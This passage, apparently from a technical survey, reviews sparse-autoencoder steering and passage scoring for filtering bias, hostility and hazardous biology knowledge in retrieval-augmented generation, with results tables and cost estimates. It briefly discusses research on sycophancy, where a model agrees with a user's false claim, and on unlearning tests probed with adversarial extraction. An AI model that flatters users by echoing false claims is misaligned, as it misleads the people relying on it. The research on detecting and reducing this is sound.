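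A selection of passages can also be biased even when every passage is fair. Suppose someone asks the housing assistant about burglaries and it retrieves five accurate news reports. Four are about suspects from one ethnic group and one is about a suspect from another, although the archive has equally many reports on both groups. On the scale that Kim and colleagues used for gender and politics, the bias of this list is $(4 - 1)/5 = 0.6$. No report contains a prejudiced feature that the operator could zero. A filter would have to count the reports about each group and replace some of them. This requires detecting only which group a report concerns, not whether it is prejudiced.

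Finally, a false claim and a true one on the same topic may differ by a single word. If one notice gives June as the closing date of the housing register and another gives March, their embeddings will be almost identical. Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, deals with a similar problem. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement, where $c$ is the user's claim, $y$ the model's response and $y^\star$ the correct answer:

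$$\text{sycophantic: } y = c \neq y^\star \qquad\qquad \text{genuine: } y = c = y^\star$$

The model repeats the claim in both cases. The only difference lies in $y^\star$, which may appear nowhere in the prompt.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct can reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing agreement with correct statements. The steering vector was the difference between two averages. The model represents the two kinds of agreement in different subspaces, but the vector projects equally onto both, so steering also made the model less likely to agree with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round.

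Suppressing sycophantic agreement can also weaken genuine agreement. In a toy example, if sycophantic agreement is $(1, 1)$ and genuine agreement is $(1, -1)$, the direction $(1, 0)$ captures what they share, so subtracting it weakens both equally. The two differ in the second entry, so a direction that separates them better may exist.

A feature for truth can at best reflect what the model has learned. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes single features in Phi-3 Mini that seem to respond to true statements. Across the possible answers to MMLU questions, these features were strongest on the correct one 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 68.8 per cent for the model's own answers. If the model learned that the register closes in March, such a feature would probably be weak on a new notice that correctly gives June. A filter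 built on it would then remove the notice, even though retrieval is meant to supply such updates.

### Social and political bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early quantitative test of steering against bias. It used Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, and did not involve retrieval. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias or political ideology from the 34 million in an SAE. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations for both the question and the answer. The main tests were BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Multiples between −5 and 5 left general knowledge mostly intact, but multiples outside that range damaged it badly.

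The features often affected biases other than the ones targeted. Moving a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent and anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, although the feature does not appear to be active in texts about immigration. A feature specific to immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 per cent. On BBQ, a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent.

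The label of that last feature can also mislead. It comes from the texts that activate the feature, not from the effect of strengthening it, so strengthening a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias does not necessarily reduce that bias.

Features for neutrality and balance were the most useful. Strengthening a feature for multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, including by 17 per cent for age and 7 per cent for disability, while accuracy stayed about the same. The overall bias score fell by only about 3 per cent. This method amplifies a feature rather than suppressing one, so the operator does not need to find every biased feature. Anthropic also found in preliminary tests that changing the prompt had effects about as strong and as well targeted as steering, which would make prompting the easier option if the result holds up.

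Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, came closer to RAG, because some of their prompts contained a patient's hospital notes. They began by looking for features in two Gemma-2 models that predict whether a patient is Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mention race, but the best single feature still reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. (AUROC is the chance that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

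In both models, this feature was active on mentions of Black identity and also on stigmatising terms such as "cocaine". In the smaller model it was also active on gunshot wounds and incarceration. The feature therefore mixes the group with stereotypes about it. When it was strengthened, the share of patients the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features that represent white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason.

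Suppression worked fairly well on a simple task, in which Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition. The table shows the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No edit | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 99 | 84 | 73 |

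Zeroing race features did very little on more realistic tasks. The models read the same notes or scenario, with the patient described as either Black or white, and decided whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. The bias was the gap between the two versions in how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". Zeroing seven to nine race features left this gap unchanged in three of five tests. In the other two, the gap fell by 0.05 from 0.51 and by 0.03 from 0.18. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tests and over-corrected in the fifth.

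Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model's representation of race may be more spread out, and more entangled with clinical concepts, when the model processes a detailed note. Retrieved passages are also detailed, so results on the realistic tasks probably better predict what zeroing would achieve in RAG.

Simple benchmarks can hide this problem. SHIFT removes unwanted cues from a classifier, and in its test on biographies it zeroes SAE features related to gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this test is too easy to show that the method works, because features tied to particular words could be enough to pass it. Such features would be of little use for the hospital notes, which rarely mention race.

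Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, extract a gender direction from a generator without an SAE or labelled data. They report that a projection-based edit along this direction reduces gender bias in the model's predictions.

Select-and-project, a method from 2025, uses an SAE to find the direction to remove but edits the original vector. In tests on image search with CLIP, it selected 16 features that predict gender, combined their encoder weights into one direction, and projected that direction out of the image embeddings. Features for men and for women both contain general information about people, such as their hair and eyes. The combined direction is roughly the difference between the two sets of features, so the shared information cancels. Because the method does not decode anything, it leaves no reconstruction residual.

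The table shows results for searches of celebrity photographs by hair colour. Gender imbalance is measured over the top 500 images, and lower is better. Search accuracy is measured by AUROC.

| Edit to the image embeddings | Gender imbalance | Search accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Selected features zeroed, residual restored | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Select-and-project | 0.079 | 0.752 |
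| Direction from an ordinary linear classifier | 0.146 | 0.754 |

Zeroing reduced the imbalance most but left the search little better than guessing. Select-and-project achieved about two-thirds of that reduction with almost no loss in search quality. But it handles only attributes with two values, so race or religion would need a different version.

The same approach reduced aggressiveness and sycophancy in Llama-3 8B Instruct, with gains up to 3.6 times as large as those from zeroing features. Given Buchan's result, any claim of reduced sycophancy needs a check that the model still agrees with true statements.

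Features can also measure bias without changing anything. BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, builds a vector of SAE features for each concept and compares angles. For the concept "doctor", the score is

$$S = \big|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\big|$$

A score of zero means the generator associates doctors equally with men and women. In three models, the scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.94 with one standard measure of biased behaviour. With other measures, the correlation ranged from −0.94 to 1.00. BiasLens could help an operator decide which biases to test for, but it can't replace the tests.

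### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of a model's dangerous knowledge. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right. A good edit would lower a model's accuracy to that level without affecting its knowledge of ordinary biology.

Dangerous biology is difficult to suppress selectively because it shares many concepts with ordinary biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) examined features that were active on a WMDP question in a small Gemma model. Clamping biology features could suppress the knowledge with few side effects, while clamping random features either had no effect or did wider damage. But the paper's main example is a feature for evolution, natural selection and mutations,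 which a school biology textbook would also activate.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to choose features more narrowly by keeping those that were common in texts on dangerous biology and rare in texts on safe biology. Their first method sets five such features to −300 whenever they are active. The second uses ten such features only as a trigger. If any of them exceeds 0.05, the method sets another feature, whose label relates to refusal, to −500.

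The table compares both with RMU, a training method that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous texts. It shows accuracy in per cent for Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Dangerous biology (WMDP) | Other subjects (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Five features clamped | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal feature clamped on a trigger | 27.2 | 53.5 |

The triggered edit brought accuracy closest to random guessing but lowered accuracy on other subjects by 3.6 points, while RMU did not lower it at all. Those subjects were mainly history, geography, ageing and computer science, so the test is weak evidence of whether a biology student would still get good answers.

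Low accuracy also doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. When Khoriaty and colleagues tried to extract answers with adversarial text, the edited model wrote gibberish, as did the RMU model. Setting a feature to −500 probably breaks the output whenever the trigger fires, and in a RAG system a single retrieved passage could fire it.

Results on WMDP also may not carry over to RAG, because WMDP tests what a model learned in training, while a RAG generator can also get dangerous details from a retrieved passage, as the models in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests did. The triggered method might still work, because its features should also be active on the passage, but Khoriaty and colleagues did not test it with documents in the prompt.

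### Scoring passages instead of editing vectors

An operator who can detect unwanted content can leave the vectors alone and drop or demote the passages that contain it. The toolkit of Jiang and colleagues offers one way to score them. A language model reads each passage, and an SAE turns the activation at every token $t$ into feature strengths $z_{t,i}$. The operator describes the unwanted property in words, and the toolkit finds a set $F$ of features with matching labels. The passage's score is

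$$h(d) = \sum_{i \in F} a_i \,\max_t z_{t,i}$$

where the weight $a_i$ is larger for features that match the description better.

Jiang and colleagues use such scores to find texts, but an operator could also subtract them from the retriever's score:

$$s'(q, d) = q^\top u_d - \lambda\,h(d)$$

In the earlier toy example, the hostile post scored 0.96 and the air-quality report 0.80. If $h$ is 0.9 for the post and zero for the report, then $\lambda = 0.2$ lowers the post's score to 0.78 and ranks the report first. Unlike zeroing a feature in the query, the penalty also works for neutral questions. The operator can compute $h$ once, when building the index, and use it with a hosted generator.

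The score uses the maximum over all tokens, so one insulting sentence counts fully even in a long post. The drawback is that one slur quoted in a history of racism counts just as much.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well the features find texts with a given tone, format or style of reasoning. They used six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, and a language model judged which texts matched. The features generally did as well as ordinary embeddings or better, and worked best on text similar to the chat conversations the SAE was trained on. Combining them with the strongest embedding method worked better than either alone.

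About 4,000 of the SAE's 65,536 features have no description, possibly because Goodfire, which supplied the SAE, removed many of the harmful ones, which a safety filter would need most. In a sample of 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion. That pattern may be real, but a filter that relied on it could demote passages just because they discuss a minority.

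Ahsan and Wallace give another reason to check feature labels on the collection in use. In their hospital notes, a feature with a public label about vehicle maintenance was active on text about heart-valve replacements, so they had a language model write new descriptions from the notes.

An SAE is also probably not the best detector. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAE features did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. In the image-search experiment, the direction built from SAE features reduced gender imbalance and the ordinary classifier's direction did not, but that experiment tested editing, not detection. An operator with a few hundred labelled passages should probably try an ordinary classifier first. SAE features are more attractive when there are no labels or when the operator needs to see why the filter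 dropped a passage.

### When detection does not lead to correction

Even very accurate detection inside a model may not be enough to correct its output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an overdose. In its answers, Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

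Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model act on this information. They clamped the 20 SAE features most strongly linked to hazards. They also pushed activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for recognised ones, at layer 22 in one test and layer 23 in another. A further test used Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through labelled concepts.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
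| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 22 (strongest setting) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 23 (strongest setting) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The best edit left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected, and the labelled concepts in Steerling did no better than random ones.

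The headline figures probably overstate the gap between what Qwen represents and what it writes. One figure is an AUROC and the other is a detection rate, so they are not directly comparable. The keyword search that classified the answers was also strict, and a refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent.

The probe's AUROC of 0.982 may also partly reflect its ability to recognise writing style rather than hazards. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which 12 were hazards. A probe that could only distinguish these two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

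The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. This SAE learned from only 62,662 activations, all from the 400 test cases, and was barely sparse, with an average of 1,455 active features per token. Clamping its features did not change any of the model's outputs, although decoding alone usually disturbs a generator at least a little. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the edit, but a fault in the set-up could have produced the same result.

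Their task was to bring out a missing warning, not to suppress harmful text, so the success rates may not carry over to a content filter. A filter could still use the probe as they suggest, as a separate monitor that flags doubtful cases for a person to review without trying to steer the model.

Operators can handle retrieved passages even more simply by dropping the flagged ones, which keeps them out of the prompt regardless of what the generator's later layers do.

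## Choosing features, setting the strength and the cost at run time

An operator who edits a generator with an SAE has to choose a feature and decide how far to move it. The feature most active on hostile text may respond only to what the model reads and have little effect on what it writes, so suppressing it may not make the output less hostile. Moving even a well-chosen feature too far can ruin the text. Prompting and other simple tools avoid both problems, so an SAE edit is worth using only if its benefits justify the extra work.

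### Features that detect and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly change the text it generates. They tell them apart using the logit lens. This method takes the generator's last step, which normally turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to a feature's direction $w_j$. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list $L_j$ of the tokens the feature would promote if its direction went straight to the output.

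For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in $L_j$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L_j|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature a great deal. They find the token from $L_j$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

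$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

Two features of Gemma-2 models show the difference. One in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Strengthening it has no useful effect at moderate settings, and at a high setting the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, is for hair and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it leads the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

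Few features score highly on both measures. In the first half of the layers, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. In the layers between, both scores are low.

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score helps to choose features for steering. They generated texts of up to 20 tokens and counted the tokens that came from $L_j$. Without filtering, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. Restricting the choice to later layers gave about 0.8, so the gain from the output score does not come only from selecting later layers.

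This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count both use the tokens in $L_j$. The score may also miss features that act indirectly. The refusal feature in O'Brien and colleagues' work was located just after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and still raised refusals sharply. A feature like that could change an answer through later layers without promoting any recognisable set of words.

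A content filter should use an input feature to score passages or trigger an edit, and an output feature to change the answer. CorrSteer also tries to find output features, using activations recorded during generation. The output score measures the effect of strengthening a feature, but an operator who wants to suppress a concept needs to know the effect of weakening the feature. A neutral prompt can't show this, because zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. The operator would have to zero the feature on texts that contain the concept and measure how much less of it the model writes. A retriever writes no tokens, so the equivalent test is to measure how much the edit changes the list of results.

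### Setting the strength

The usable range of strengths can be narrow. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) strengthened a feature for dogs while a model completed a sentence beginning "I wish". At half the chosen strength, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about how valuable every person is and then added some barking. At the chosen strength, it produced dog-related words mixed with stray characters, and at double that strength the text became incoherent.

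The usable range also differs between models, partly because their SAEs produce numbers on different scales. The average strength of an active feature is about 1.8 in GPT-2 Small and about 280 in Gemma-3-1B, so adding 5 to a feature is a large change in GPT-2 Small but a negligible one in Gemma-3-1B.

Their method, ContrastiveSteer, chooses features and sets the strength in three steps:

1. Average each feature's strength over texts on the target topic, and subtract its average over general text. Set negative results to zero and divide by the largest, which gives a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1.
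2. At run time, change every feature in proportion to its score, $z'_i = z_i + \alpha s_i$.
3. For a new model $m$, scale the strength that worked in a reference model by the ratio of average active strengths, $\alpha_m = \alpha_{\text{ref}}\,\bar z_m / \bar z_{\text{ref}}$.

The reference model is GPT-2, with $\alpha_{\text{ref}} = 5$ and $\bar z_{\text{ref}} = 1.792$. The table compares the calibrated strengths with the best strengths found by searching many settings. The gain measures how much more similar the model's output becomes to texts on the target topic.

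| Model | Best strength in search | Calibrated strength | Gain at best | Gain at calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 5.0 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 5.0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 500 | 792 | 0.239 | 0.232 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 17.6 | 0.207 | 0.206 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that calibration recovers 93 to 99 per cent of the best gain. Only the Gemma rows are a real test of the formula, because the reference value came from GPT-2 and Pythia's features are similar in scale to GPT-2's. For Gemma, the calibrated strengths were off by more than a third but the gains hardly changed, so a rough estimate seems to be enough.

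However, the gain is a weak measure of quality because it can rise with the amount of topic vocabulary even when the text makes little sense. One steered GPT-2 output about finance is mostly a string of currency amounts. Across the finance test, only 7.8 per cent of the word pairs in GPT-2's output were distinct, but the paper still classes the result as a success. The method also made the text much less fluent at the settings with the highest gains.

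Joshi and colleagues propose detecting bad settings with a measure called contamination, the average of $z'_i(1 - s_i)$ over all features and tokens. It is high when much of the activity is in features unrelated to the topic. In Gemma-2-2B, a value of 1.029 revealed a collapse. But in Gemma-3-1B, contamination was 0.332 at a strength too low to have any effect and 0.301 at one that worked, a difference hardly large enough to tell the two apart.

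All these experiments steer text toward a topic. A filter needs to steer text away from one, and Joshi and colleagues note that topic steering has not been shown to do this reliably. Unlike zeroing, subtraction and clamping need calibration, as shown by the accuracy losses that O'Brien and colleagues found with clamping. A single fixed strength is crude when inputs differ, so C²U's gate sets the size of the edit separately for each query.

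### Predicting the effect of an edit

Finding a good strength by trial and error is expensive. If an operator tries eight strengths on 100 features with 100 prompts each, the model has to write 80,000 answers. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights alone could show which features need a large push. They define a feature's steering cost as the smallest tested strength that raises the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points:

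$$\alpha^*(j) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, j) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

Here $B(\alpha, j)$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses when feature $j$ is added at strength $\alpha$. They compared this cost with neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE.

Features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less steering. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that the required strength always fell as density rose. The AUROC column shows how well the geometric measures, combined with a measure of which features are active together, separated features that needed a strength of 3 or less from the rest.

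| Model and layer | SAE features | Correlation of density with cost | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.288 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | −0.435 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | −0.512 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.546 | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | −0.188 | 0.653 |

The proposed explanation is that steering a feature also moves its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ along one adds about $\alpha c$ along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, moving them strengthens the effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were on average 3.4 times as closely aligned with the general refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

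The prediction is useful for ranking candidates but not for choosing a strength, because it explained almost none of the variation in the actual cost. In Qwen3-8B, it did not rank the features that responded. It also failed in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where the same nominal strengths were effectively about 2.5 times as strong as in layer 22 and the text broke down. The measurements are also rough, because the keyword search missed 42.5 per cent of refusals in a check.

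Khan and colleagues only strengthened features that encourage refusal and left suppression for later work. Their result could well reverse for suppression. Closely packed neighbouring features help when an operator strengthens a concept, but they may preserve part of the concept when the operator zeroes only one feature, as the overlapping delay feature did in the earlier bridge example.

Crowding may also increase side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction at the last token of many Wikipedia texts. The study measured two properties. Stability is the extent to which the edit changes the model's predictions in the same way in every text:

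$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\big|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the token scores for text $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ the average change over $N$ texts. The second property, collateral, is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the token scores.

In GPT-2, features in crowded neighbourhoods disturbed more of the later features, with a correlation of 0.466. In Llama-3.1-8B, the size of a feature's direct effect on the token scores best predicted this disturbance, with a correlation of 0.464. No single property was the best predictor in all four models.

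For a practical test, Duan trained a regression on some features, used it to rank others, and then steered on new texts with the features predicted to be cleanest and messiest. Each group had 25 to 32 features. Higher stability and lower collateral are better.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
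| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Both differences were statistically significant in GPT-2. Pythia improved significantly only in stability, and Gemma and Llama only in collateral. Collateral fell by about a quarter in Llama but by less than 4 per cent in Gemma. An operator could use such a ranking to drop poor candidates early, but would have to refit it for each model and still test the remaining features. Duan tested only additions, so the ranking may not hold for zeroing.

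### Prompting, fine-tuning and mean differences

An operator can also tell the generator what to do in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector. Each method had to work a given concept into the model's reply to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

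The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B at two layers. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 train edits to the activations. The last two rows are from Arad and colleagues, who reran the SAE part of the benchmark.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
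| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Arad and colleagues reply that the benchmark's features were badly chosen, and that filtering features by output score improves results two- to threefold over the original SAE scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

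Before any filtering, the new run scored nearly three times as high as the original at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. They took the other methods' scores from the original paper, so small differences between the last row and the rows above it mean little. The filter also removes concepts whose features score too low, while the other averages cover every concept. An operator who has to suppress a particular concept can't drop it, even if its feature scores too low.

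*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a second reply, which blames the benchmark's feature labels, written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics, and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and chose a separate strength for each feature. For several forums, the scores were about equal to the published LoRA score.

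Skipping the output score reduced performance only modestly. This seems to conflict with the claim that a feature's activity on the input is a poor guide to its effect, though matching features to human tags over thousands of posts is a stricter test than checking a list of top examples. The choice of concepts also favours the SAE, since it starts from all available tags and keeps the ones the SAE represents best. Prompting scored higher on these tags than on the original labels, so the concepts were probably easier.

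SAE steering still did worse than prompting in both replies. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting benefits from the model's training to follow instructions, which can make the comparison seem unfair, but an operator has no reason to give up that advantage. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

AxBench tests adding a concept, so it doesn't show which method suppresses one best. In earlier experiments that compared prompting with feature editing on bias, prompting usually did as well or better, except in Ahsan and Wallace's simple task of inventing patients. It would be sensible to try an instruction first, such as telling the housing assistant to ignore claims about ethnic groups, and to consider editing activations only if that fails.

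An SAE can also help to build a better steering vector in advance, so that the SAE itself doesn't have to run at inference time. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They keep only the features that differ most between examples with and without a concept, rebuild the activations from them, add back the reconstruction residual and use the mean difference between the two sets as the steering vector. With 1,000 features kept, this vector worked better than an ordinary mean difference for five of six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate for sycophancy rose from 16 to 22 per cent, but each test had only 50 prompts, so the gain was three more successful answers. The same procedure gave mixed results when applied to linear probes.

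### Computation and memory

The cost of an SAE edit depends heavily on how much of the SAE has to run. Take an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. The encoder multiplies each activation by every row of its matrix, which requires

$$131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 = 536{,}870{,}912$$

multiplications per token. The model itself needs roughly one multiplication per weight, or 8 billion, so the encoder adds about 7 per cent. Decoding is cheap if the program skips inactive features. With 50 active features, it takes only 204,800 multiplications.

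At two bytes per number, the encoder and decoder together occupy about 2.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. Some methods, such as REINS, use an SAE at every layer. With SAEs of this width at all 32 layers, the encoders alone would require about 17 billion multiplications per token, more than twice as many as the model, and the SAEs would occupy about 69 gigabytes.

The operator can avoid most of this work by editing one feature and restoring the residual. The edited activation is then $x + (c - z_j)\,w_j$, which involves only feature $j$. Some SAEs, including the Gemma Scope set for Google's Gemma 2 models, give each feature its own threshold instead of using TopK. In those, $z_j$ depends on a single row of the encoder, so finding it takes 4,096 multiplications and applying the edit takes another 4,096. With TopK, the program has to compute all 131,072 values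 to determine whether feature $j$ is among the largest. Decoding without restoring the residual also requires the full SAE. Adding a fixed steering vector takes even less computation than editing one feature, because it needs no encoder.

In RAG, the amount of computation also depends on which tokens the edit covers. The prompt in the earlier example, with eight passages and a short question, has about 1,055 tokens. Running the full encoder on all of them would take 566 billion multiplications before the first word of the answer. Starting the edit at the last token of the prompt avoids nearly all of these multiplications.

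The retriever's edit takes much less computation because it happens once per query. Shin and Kim's encoder, with 12,288 features and embeddings of 1,024 entries, needs about 12.6 million multiplications. Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured 0.0445 milliseconds per stored vector with a much larger SAE, so the delay for a single query should rarely matter.

That figure doesn't apply to a generator, because when it writes one token at a time for one user, reading the weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. On a processor that reads 2 terabytes per second, the encoder's 1.07 gigabytes would add about half a millisecond per token, compared with about 8 milliseconds for the model. This is only an estimate, and an inefficient hook could add more delay than the SAE itself, so an operator should time the edit on the actual server.

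### Maintaining edits for different models and users

An SAE works only with the model and layer that supplied its training activations. Zhao and colleagues name this as a limitation of their denoising method, since many models have no public SAE. If the housing office replaces its generator, it needs a new SAE with new labels, and it must choose the features and strengths again. Even a second SAE trained for the same model may need new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

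The retriever and generator also need separate SAEs, because their vectors differ in length and meaning. Feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the other. An operator who wants to suppress hostility in both places has to find and test a feature for each, and the two features may respond to different texts. For example, the retriever's feature might respond to insults but not coded language, while the generator's responds to both.

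A server usually processes requests from many users together, and they may need different edits. A journalist studying hostile posts might need the filter off while the public assistant has it on. Fixed steering vectors make this fairly easy. Put the activations of $B$ requests in the rows of a matrix $H$, and the $m$ available steering vectors in the rows of $V$. Then

$$H' = H + AV$$

where row $b$ of the matrix $A$ holds the strengths for request $b$, with zeros for edits that the user doesn't need. Clamping fits the same form, but the server has to compute the strengths from the current activations at each token. If only one request in the batch needs the full SAE, the program should pick out that row, or every user pays for the extra computation.

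Servers often save the results of processing shared text, such as the system's instructions, and reuse them for other users. Editing the model's activations at those tokens changes the saved results in every later layer, so users with different edits can't share them. Editing activations only at the answer's tokens avoids this problem.

Customers of a hosted generator usually can't access its activations, so they depend on the host to offer steering as a setting and to keep it working when the model changes. But they may still control the retriever. A hosted embedding service returns vectors, so a customer who stores the index can edit query vectors or train an SAE on the embeddings without access to the encoder's weights. If the search service is also hosted and returns only passages, the customer can still filter those passages and change the prompt.

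## What suppression leaves behind and what it wrongly removes

Switching off a feature does not guarantee that the concept is gone. Part of it may remain in the edited vector, and the generator may still produce content it learned in training that was filtered out of retrieval. An edit can also hide passages that people need, because a medical leaflet or a court judgment may describe the same harm that the filter targets.

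### Feature splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Zeroing one leaves the other active, but both are easy to recognise, so the operator can zero them together.

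Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature does not activate in some cases, and a more specific feature carries the general concept instead. In another SAE for the same model, a feature for words that start with "s" did not activate on "short". A feature for "short" did, and its direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S". It was only about a fifth as aligned with that concept as the general feature, but about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the concept.

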